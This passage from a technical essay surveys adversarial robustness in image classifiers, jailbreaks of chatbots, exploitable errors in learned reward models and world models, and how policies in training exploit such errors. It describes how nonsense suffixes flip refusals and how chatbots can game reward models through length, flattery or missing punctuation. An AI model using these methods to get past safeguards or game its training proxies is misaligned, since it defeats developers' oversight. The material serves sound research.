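The protection also depends on the choice of $S$. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with heavy simulated fog, which changes pixels by far more than 8/255 but leaves the objects recognizable. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average over many kinds of corruption. The usual definition also leaves out colour shifts. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that changing hue and saturation without changing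 brightness can cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

### The best robust accuracy so far

The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under the strongest attacks tried. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test and largest pixel change | Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
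| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Most robust listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026, and the others are from a list that the project last updated in March 2025. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came early. The record rose almost 22 percentage points from the work of Madry and colleagues to October 2020, when it reached 65.87%. It had risen only another eight points by 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues set the present record. A later network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

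The leaderboard does not include every network, so researchers may have achieved better results than its best figures, though better attacks could lower those figures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported "intriguing glimpses of promise" in larger data sets and models, but attributed the difficulty of going further to the large amount of computation needed to attack images during training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard and found that the newest dated from 2024. That could mean that progress has stopped, or that fewer people are submitting networks.

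Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust network with ordinary networks of the same design, where figures existed, and found that the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. The gap is wider against the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 6.3% of ordinary images wrong, more than twelve times as many as the best ordinary one. Someone who doesn't expect an attack therefore has a good reason to use the vulnerable network.

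### Whether more computing power would be enough

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale alone could take adversarial training. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect artificial images, one of these formulas becomes

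$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not a step size). The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but $E$ remains however large both become.

The formula implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images, and that network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times the computing power, each should grow roughly tenfold. Following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record was 70.69%, set by a network with 267 million parameters and the same amount of training computation.

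Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off near 90%, which is about where they put human performance. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is close to a billion times the computation they used for their record network. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs. The estimate extrapolates so far that the true figure could be very different, and a new training method would change it altogether.

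The team also asked why the curve levels off below 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three team members looked at those images and, on average, classified about 64% of them correctly. If people would get all the other images right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very near the predicted ceiling.

Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

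So the benchmark overstates the problem, but not by much. The other 1,902 images, 72% of the network's failures, still showed the right object clearly enough for the team to count them as valid. The human accuracy of 90.46% also needs care, since it comes from three people who worked on the study. It doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at their own weaknesses, because this attack was designed to fool the network and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system.

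### Attacks that change what people see

Attacks on robust networks tend to look different from attacks on ordinary ones. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that Madry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. When attacks were allowed to change an image enough to fool this network, they often made changes a person would understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4. The altered images still contained some meaningless specks.

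In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such changes also alter what people see in photographs. They took four versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively. They used each network to alter photographs, either to remove the correct category or to produce a chosen wrong one. They then showed the pictures, each for a fifth of a second, to 119 people recruited online, who chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, for each picture.

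The changes had a Euclidean length of up to 30. On this scale, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance between two images is 388. A change of length 30, spread evenly across the image, alters each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. That is visible, but random noise of the same length does not affect which category people choose.

Changes made with the ordinary network hardly affected people either. But when the changes were made with the network trained to resist changes of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph at length 30. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on length, had no effect.

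The effect was nearly the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it. It also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on images that began as noise (70%), though the noise images often looked unconvincing.

These results make it harder to claim that adversarial vulnerability is peculiar to machines. Human vision shares an important part of the pattern, in that the category people assign to an image is stable under random noise but can switch after a change of the same size in a carefully chosen direction. Researchers had missed this in people because they had no good way to find those directions. Robust networks model human vision well enough that researchers could use them to find some.

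But people still withstand much larger changes than ordinary networks do. In the example from Ford and colleagues, an ordinary network's nearest error was only 0.024 from an ImageNet photograph, a change far too faint to see. The changes that redirected people's answers were over a thousand times larger. Adversarial training removes a good deal of this fragility and brings networks much closer to people. Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second network with the same robust training.

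It is also debatable whether the people were making errors. If nearly everyone sees a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, perhaps the picture now shows a bird. An artist can turn a drawing of one animal into another with a few strokes, and nobody would say the viewer was mistaken to see the new animal. Gaziv and colleagues may likewise have found small changes that alter what a picture depicts, or they may have found real weaknesses in human vision that a search can exploit. The experiments don't decide between these interpretations, because they record which category people chose, and there is no standard for what a picture looks like beyond what people see in it.

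Robustness also does not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 others from RobustBench. A network can give the same answer under small changes to every photograph it was trained on and still classify other images differently from a person.

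### Two predictions from 2018

In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether anyone could remove these irregularities. Yudkowsky expected that by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent would have "squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. He added that nobody could remove them "just by using more computing power in bounded in-universe amounts". Christiano's prediction about adversarial training was more hopeful, but it was conditional on enough capacity and data.

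The dated prediction has held so far. Several companies say they are trying to build such systems, and even a ten-class image classifier with the best known defence fails on about a quarter of attacked images. The word "competitive" also matters, because the most robust networks are clearly less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard networks.

Yudkowsky's claim about computing power is harder to judge. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on this test would take $10^{30}$ operations. This broadly supports his claim, because that is an enormous amount of computation for classifying small images. But the estimate contradicts the claim if the claim is taken literally, because the number is finite.

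Christiano was right that robust accuracy would rise as networks and data sets grew. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet as well. Capacity plausibly matters because a robust classifier has to correctly classify a small ball of inputs around each image, not just the image itself. But Christiano didn't say how much capacity and data would be enough, so no failure to date can refute his claim.

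*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) treats the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that the squiggles may be removable, perhaps with methods that need more computation. This is a fair reading, because attacks on a network with only meaningless squiggles would not move people towards a chosen category. Still, the record has not advanced since. On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky has been right about what would exist by now, though Christiano may still be right about what is possible.

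Both men were also discussing something broader than the benchmarks measure. RobustBench counts errors that a fixed set of programs can find within a small distance of a test photograph. A powerful intelligence would search more widely and more effectively, so even a perfect score would not refute Yudkowsky. A commenter on the post pointed out that adversarial training needs a list of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every input the attacker might choose. When the attacker is a highly capable AI choosing among possible futures, that list includes practically everything, and the usual shortcut of giving every nearby image the same label no longer works. Asking people to label strange cases is slow, and their judgement may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

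### Why "close" is hard to define for text

The same difficulty arises with language models because text can only change by whole tokens. Carlini roughly estimates that a model has 100,000 possible tokens and a prompt has a thousand words. If each word is one token, about $10^8$ other prompts differ from the original in a single token and about $5\times10^{15}$ differ in two. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a search cannot simply follow a slope from one to the other.

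None of the obvious measures of distance works well:

- Counting changed tokens makes an added "not" look like a tiny change and a faithful paraphrase like a huge one.
- Comparing the numbers by which a network represents the two texts gives gradual distances, but the network under test then helps to decide which texts count as close.
- Asking people whether two texts mean the same gets nearest to what matters, but it is far too slow to use inside a training loop.

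This leaves the objective of adversarial training without a clear set $S$. The loss is also uncertain. An image has a correct label, but Carlini points out that no formula equals 1 whenever a reply contains dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. Researchers have to optimize a stand-in, and a model that does well on it may still give dangerous instructions when asked in another way.

He still thinks that text might be the easier problem, because it has far fewer dimensions than an image. He worries more about how to check whether a defence works. He said he could find out in two days for an image classifier, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. A claim that a chatbot resists attack therefore depends mostly on how persistently people have tried to break it.

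### Failures of refusal and failures of perception

Suppose the philosophy student trains her chatbot to refuse requests to write whole essays for the course. A classmate words such a request in an unusual way, and the chatbot writes an excellent essay on Nietzsche. The essay is what the classmate wanted, so the chatbot interpreted the request correctly, but its trained refusal did not carry over to the new wording.

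If a trivial change to a question about Kant makes a chatbot answer as though the question were about Mill, the chatbot has misread its input. This is a failure of perception like those of image classifiers.

Most public discussion of attacks on chatbots concerns getting them to answer requests they were trained to refuse. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) trace this weakness to the order of training. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text, then train it on examples of requests to decline. The model can act on many more inputs than those examples cover. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to adding security to a computer system after building it, which usually leaves gaps.

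They also say that a new defence takes much more effort than a new attack. One comparison of nine attacks and four defences found the defences "generally ineffective". They report that one simple attack on developers' standing instructions worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. That attack exploited a different weakness, which is that a language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as one continuous text, with no strict boundary between them. The model can therefore read every word correctly and still be wrong about whose instructions to follow.

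Larger models are not reliably safer from attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research on language models which found that robustness, unlike ordinary accuracy, does not consistently improve with size. The trend in image classifiers is more favourable, but it comes from networks trained on attacked images. Extra capacity helps those networks resist attacks because they are trained to do so. Without such training, there is no particular reason for a larger language model's extra capacity to make it more robust.

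Developers can also let a model use more computing power while it answers, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examines how to use that computation to improve robustness. A model that reasons before it replies may identify an oddly worded request as one it should decline. Reasoning should help less when a model has misidentified what a picture shows, because the reasoning starts from that mistake.

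When a language model fails to refuse a prompt, the failure is often poor evidence about smoothness. If the prompt's wording is very different from anything in the safety training, a model whose behaviour varies gradually could fail as easily as one whose behaviour changes sharply. Gradual variation might even contribute, if the effect of safety training fades with distance from its examples and the model answers everything, as it did before that training.

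Other cases are direct evidence against smoothness. Sometimes adding a short piece of text that means nothing to a reader changes the model's response from a refusal to a full answer, even though a person would consider the request unchanged. This resembles an adversarial image, whether the model has misread the request or was nearly undecided between refusing and complying. An overall success rate for attacks on a chatbot usually combines such cases with thoroughly reworded requests, so even a very high rate is weak evidence of how smooth the model is.

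## Errors in learned reward models and other learned proxies

Failures are easier to identify in a reward model than in a chatbot. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that no formula identifies a harmful reply, but a reward model has clearly made a mistake if it scores a bad answer above a good one. Researchers have found many such mistakes. The best understood are broad tendencies, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly, but some are strange enough to look like sharp exploits.

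### How comparisons become scores

A reward model usually learns from pairs of replies in which a rater has picked the better one. If the model gives the preferred reply a score of $r_w$ and the other a score of $r_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a difference in scores into a probability. Engineers call this the Bradley–Terry loss, after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952.

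Suppose the philosophy student's reward model gives reply A a score of 1 and reply B a score of 2, but the rater preferred A. A's score minus B's is $-1$, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The gradient pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with a strength of 0.73. Once A is ahead by 2, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the strength of each push is 0.12.

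A reward model's loss is computed only on replies that raters saw. If all of them had punctuation, the scores of replies without punctuation depend on how the network happens to generalize.

Comparisons can leave the scores undetermined even for qualities that raters did see, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Suppose that in every pair, the preferred reply is one unit more accurate and also mentions Nietzsche once more. One reward model could give 2 points for each unit of accuracy, another could give 2 points for each mention, and a third could give 1 point for each unit of accuracy and 1 for each mention. All three score the preferred reply 2 points higher, so they fit the data equally well. But they give 0, 20 and 10 points to a reply that mentions Nietzsche ten times and has zero accuracy. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not show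 which model is right.

### Rewording an answer without changing its quality

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models still rank paired answers correctly after edits that leave the better answer better. It applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs. Some edits put ten quotation marks around the text, added typos or paraphrased it. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a wrong one.

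All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested became less accurate when the inputs were edited, and some edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In the original maths problems, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, apparently because it had learned to use the format as a clue. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original answers was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

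A ranking can flip because an edit changed a score a lot or because the two answers were nearly tied, so these figures alone don't show how steeply the scores change. But Wu and colleagues found edits that changed the scores drastically while hardly affecting the rankings. They chose the edits by hand, without searching for any particular model's weaknesses, and expected a targeted search to do more damage.

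*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies a similar test to reward models that judge a robot's progress towards a goal. It keeps the robot's behaviour fixed and changes the wording of the goal. It counts a "score crossing" when the score means failure under one wording and success under an equivalent one. This is an error whichever wording is treated as the original.

### Good answers and gamed ones

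*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct test, built from 1,203 pairs that each contain a good answer and a gamed one. For 784 of the pairs, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers, which cover law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test, and their gamed answers include some that address a slightly different question and some that hide a mistake behind polished writing.

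Eight reward models scored the good answer above the gamed one in 68% to 84% of held-out test pairs. Every model did much worse on at least one kind of flaw in the gamed answer. One model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time when the gamed answer left out appropriate caveats. Larger models were not reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters did slightly worse overall than one with 3 billion.

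Liu and colleagues then looked for the source of these errors inside the models. The last step of such a model computes

$$r=w\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is a list of internal values that represents the prompt and the answer, and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of flaw, the researchers took the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly and averaged the difference in $h$ between the gamed answer and the good one. This gave them a direction in the space of internal values. If they removed the part of $w$ that lay along it, the score no longer responded to movement in that direction.

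Liu and colleagues also estimated a direction for general style, which reflects polish and elaboration, and split each error direction into a style part and a remainder. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 percentage points on average. Removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole error direction raised it by 16.7. They concluded that the errors come from several internal directions acting together, not from isolated surface cues such as length.

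There is good evidence that more than style is involved, but the directions need not interact. The score is a weighted sum, so each direction contributes to it independently. Removing either part alone may leave most wrong rankings unchanged even if removing both corrects them, because a ranking flips only when enough of the gamed answer's advantage is gone. The number of directions also depends partly on the method, which assigns one to each kind of flaw the researchers target.

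*RewardExplainer* (2026) examines 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, one of the eight models, and identifies six patterns that the model may wrongly reward. They include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

### Slopes and apparent spikes

Length is the clearest example of a slope. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. In an older one, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61, where 1 would mean that a longer answer always scored higher. Several newer models, which their developers had trained not to favour long answers, had the opposite fault on school maths problems. They gave too little credit to long correct answers, so wrong answers outscored them more often.

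Expressions of doubt also change the score. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models tended to score a blunt wrong answer above a hedged one.

Flattery is another broad error. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then scored agreement with the user above the right answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The experiment only compares agreeing with not agreeing, so it doesn't show whether the error is a slope, where more flattery earns a higher score, or something closer to a plateau. Either way, a chatbot could exploit it by agreeing with everyone a little more often.

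The best candidates for spikes come from deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to write replies that one reward model scored very high and a second scored very low. A large disagreement suggests that a reply is unlike the training data and probably bad. For each reward model attacked, people then compared 50 of these replies with ordinary ones.

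| Reward model attacked | Bad replies that scored well | Attacks that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repetition of the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Text without punctuation | 79% |

The attacks worked on most of the prompts, so each weakness covers many replies. The errors still look like spikes because nobody would expect such replies to score well. Dropping the punctuation from an answer, for example, is a simple habit that a chatbot can apply to any prompt. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so a bug specific to one network can evidently still affect many inputs. The poor transfer also makes the attacks resemble the adversarial bugs that Nakkiran found in image classifiers.

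Tamber and colleagues used a finer search, which raised a rejected answer's score through a series of small edits. At each step, the search tried 256 altered texts and kept the highest-scoring ones. With plausible word swaps suggested by another language model, it succeeded 99.3% of the time against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. This took an average of 49 steps, or about 12,400 trial texts. The search could make progress only because partial edits already raised the score, so the score rose gradually over at least part of the path. The final answer might still sit on a sharp peak, where changing a few more words would lose the high score.

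Most known errors in reward models span a wide range of inputs, as one would expect if gradient training favours smooth functions. A policy can exploit these errors by changing its behaviour gradually.

### Repairing reward models

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model smoother by training it to give similar scores to paraphrases. If $y$ is a reply, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of it and $s$ is the score assigned in the training data, their loss is

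$$\bigl(r(y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(r(y)-r(\tilde y)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. This is a smoothness penalty that measures distance by meaning. On ordinary chat, the edits had cut the standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points, and they cut the smoother model's by only 7.9. The improvement extended to edits that the model had never trained on. It cost some accuracy on the original answers, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. When the researchers used the two models to select or train chatbot replies, another language model judged the smoother one's results better in up to 59% of comparisons.

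Paraphrase training gave little protection against the attacks that Tamber and colleagues tried. A reward model can be stable under most changes of wording and still be vulnerable to the changes that a search finds, just as image classifiers can withstand random noise but not adversarial examples.

Adversarial training works better. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary reply marked as better than an attacking one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The gain was mostly in stability, since the best chatbot was only slightly better. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. The method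 also misses any bad reply that both reward models score highly.

Tamber and colleagues trained against typing errors, token swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the average.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
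|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The repaired model was harder to attack, but a long search still usually succeeded. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection from another, so training against several kinds together worked best. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer can also raise its score, and the combined training cut the rate of this simpler failure from 2.33% to 0.03%.

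Tamber and colleagues also trained chatbots against ordinary and repaired reward models. They used a KL penalty, which grows as a chatbot's output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. The chatbots trained with the repaired reward models stayed closer to their starting model, and another language model judged their replies better than those of the other chatbots in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39% to 43%. This modest but consistent improvement occurred even though the repaired reward models still failed under attack.

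Other researchers edit reward models without retraining them. Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points by subtracting more than the full component along the error directions, but they did not train a chatbot against the edited models. Fein and colleagues reduced the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 by removing one direction from its internal values. The same approach failed for flattery because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppressed several biases by editing less than 2% of the neurons in two small reward models. Chatbots trained on these models' judgements did about as well as those trained with a leading reward model of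 70 billion parameters.

### Repairs that move the error elsewhere

Correcting for one error in a reward model can leave a chatbot free to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with a penalty on long replies. At the strongest setting, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence the chatbot expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. A likely reason is that dropping caveats reduced the length penalty and also made answers sound more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

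Checking the repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful repair and a harmful one can give identical results on any such set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, they hold the reward model, the repair and the test answers fixed and vary only the chatbot at the start of training. The repair can improve or worsen the final result, depending on which replies that chatbot already tends to write. Developers therefore have to examine replies from a chatbot optimized against the repaired model, and look for new faults as well as the old one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out that a new fault had replaced the old one.

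### Asking people again during training

Developers can also correct a reward model while the chatbot is training against it. They collect replies from the current chatbot, ask people to compare them, update the reward model and continue training. If the philosophy chatbot starts mentioning Nietzsche in its answers about Kant, the new comparisons will include some of those answers. Raters who dislike them will choose the alternatives, and the updated reward model will score such answers lower.

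Defenders of this method argue that a reward model only has to be accurate on the replies the current chatbot writes and similar ones, not on all possible text, and only for long enough to make some progress before the next update. Exploitable regions elsewhere do no harm unless training moves the chatbot towards them, and by then people will have labelled new examples. A KL penalty gives them more time to do so by slowing this movement. On this view, a vulnerable reward model mainly means that developers need more labels.

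The number of additional labels needed depends on sample efficiency, which is how much the reward model learns from each label. If a few comparisons teach it to mark down every irrelevant mention of a philosopher, people can keep up with new exploits. If they must correct nearly every exploit separately, the chatbot may find new ones faster than they can label them, and the reward model no longer saves much work. Optimists note that larger models have tended to learn new tasks from fewer labels. Pessimists reply that models remain vulnerable even after training on deliberate attacks, so training on whatever exploits appear is unlikely to do better. They also expect that teaching a chatbot superhuman abilities will take far more training than bringing out abilities it already has, and that fresh labels will not cover all of that training.

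The repair experiments give some support to each side. Two rounds of about 1,000 pairs stopped the attack that Bukharin and colleagues used. This is encouraging because their attacker was a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, much like the policy in ordinary training. But word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time after the combined training by Tamber and colleagues. A chatbot in training does not search for such swaps one prompt at a time, so the first result is probably the better guide to what relabelling can do.

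A more cautious procedure would restore an earlier version of the chatbot whenever people found an exploit, and repeat that stage of training with the corrected reward model. The final chatbot would never have received a reward for the exploits that people caught. This would require more labels and computation.

Relabelling also depends on judges who are not fooled. It moves the reward model towards the raters' opinions, so if all the raters share the same bias, new comparisons will only repeat the original error. A polished legal answer that lacks a necessary caveat might fool anyone who isn't a lawyer. AI judges can be worse than people at spotting bad replies. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron reward model, but an AI judge with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%.

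### Designs that score well and fail in reality

Engineers face a similar problem when they use data from past experiments to design proteins, materials or machine parts. They train a network, called a surrogate model, to predict how well a design will perform, and then search for the design with the highest prediction. In offline design, they cannot test new candidates during the search. A common method starts from a good known design and follows the gradient of the prediction, much as an attacker does to alter an image. The predicted performance keeps rising, but the real performance can level off or drop sharply once the design no longer resembles anything in the data.

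Conservative objective models deal with this through a form of adversarial training. While training the surrogate, engineers search for designs it scores highly and add a penalty that lowers those scores relative to the scores of known designs. The method assumes that unfamiliar designs with high predictions are probably overrated. Bukharin and colleagues made much the same assumption when they marked their attacking replies as worse. But some unfamiliar designs really are better, and the penalty can lower their scores too.

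Another method, RoMA, trains the surrogate so that small changes to the input have little effect on its prediction, then adjusts it during the search to keep it smooth around the current candidates. The smoothing was added because ordinary training had left the surrogate too easy to exploit, which counts against the idea that gradient training already provides enough smoothness. Smoothing also does little to stop a surrogate from extending a trend too far. If larger wings performed better in every past test, a smooth surrogate may predict that an enormous wing will perform better still.

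### World models that planners can exploit

Some AI systems learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to plan or to train a policy without acting in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when this is safe. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in reality, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the amount that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

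$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{but}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

Someone who relied on the world model would then choose the worse policy.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and all slight variations of it. On such a set, every world model is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in the model as in reality, or are all equally good in the model or in reality. The result still holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation.

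The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of $J$ and $\hat J$ point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one. If they point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, $J$ and $\hat J$ rank policies identically. The disagreement is therefore a difference in gradient direction, and it exists however smooth the world model is. The theorem also covers flawed reward functions, so it applies to a proxy reward even when the world is perfectly known.

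But this definition counts even a negligible disagreement, and the theorem doesn't say that a planner will find a serious one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also considers disagreements in which reality favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that rewards $t$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^t$ as much as immediate ones. The effective planning horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. No disagreement of this size can occur if the horizon is at most

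$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing the error to 0.0001, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a world model a hundred times more accurate. Any longer horizon is unsafe for some world models with the same error, but a particular model may be safe for longer.

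## Whether a trained policy finds the errors of its proxy

A policy in training searches less thoroughly than an attacker who can test thousands of edits to a single reply. To exploit an error, the policy must either happen to produce a reply that triggers it or reach one through a series of replies that each score a little higher than the last.

Trained policies tend to miss isolated spikes in the proxy, but they readily find slopes and plateaus, which account for most of the exploits researchers have caught them using.

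### What random exploration hides

Suppose a policy controls a robot arm by choosing $d$ numbers, one for each motor. During training it adds random noise to its intended action $a$, to find out which variations work better. If the noise in each number has standard deviation $\sigma$, training raises the average of the proxy over the noise instead of the proxy itself:

$$\widetilde R_\sigma(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\bigl[\widetilde R(a+\sigma\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

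As *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) points out, this is a convolution, which blurs the proxy much as an out-of-focus lens blurs a photograph. The policy can climb the blurred function using nothing but scores. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) explains that the blurred function has a gradient that one can compute without differentiating the original. In this case it is

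$$\nabla\widetilde R_\sigma(a)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon\,\widetilde R(a+\sigma\varepsilon)\bigr],$$

so if noise in some direction tends to go with higher scores, the policy moves in that direction.

Now suppose the proxy has an error in the shape of a spike, $h\,e^{-\lVert a\rVert^2/2w^2}$, with height $h$ and width $w$. The blur lowers its peak to

$$h\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

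If the spike is a tenth as wide as the noise, each dimension multiplies its height $h$ by about 0.1. The remaining bump is about $0.1h$ high with one motor, but only about $10^{-10}h$ with ten, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between scores.

Averaging over the noise leaves a constant slope unchanged. If the error is $g\cdot a$ for some fixed direction $g$, the noise adds $\sigma g\cdot\varepsilon$, which averages to zero, so the average error is still $g\cdot a$ however strong the noise and however many motors there are. Noise also makes the edge of a plateau easier to find, because without it the policy would get no signal from the plateau until it crossed the edge. If a plateau of height $h$ begins at a straight edge a distance $t$ away, the average error is $h\,\Phi(-t/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is already 16% of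 the height at a distance of $\sigma$, and it grows as the policy approaches the edge.

This blurring can make the search miss the highest point of the original objective, which is an advantage when that point is an error. Engineers usually regard the blurring as a drawback. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that the best value of the blurred objective is at most that of the original, and that the two optima are not guaranteed to be close together.

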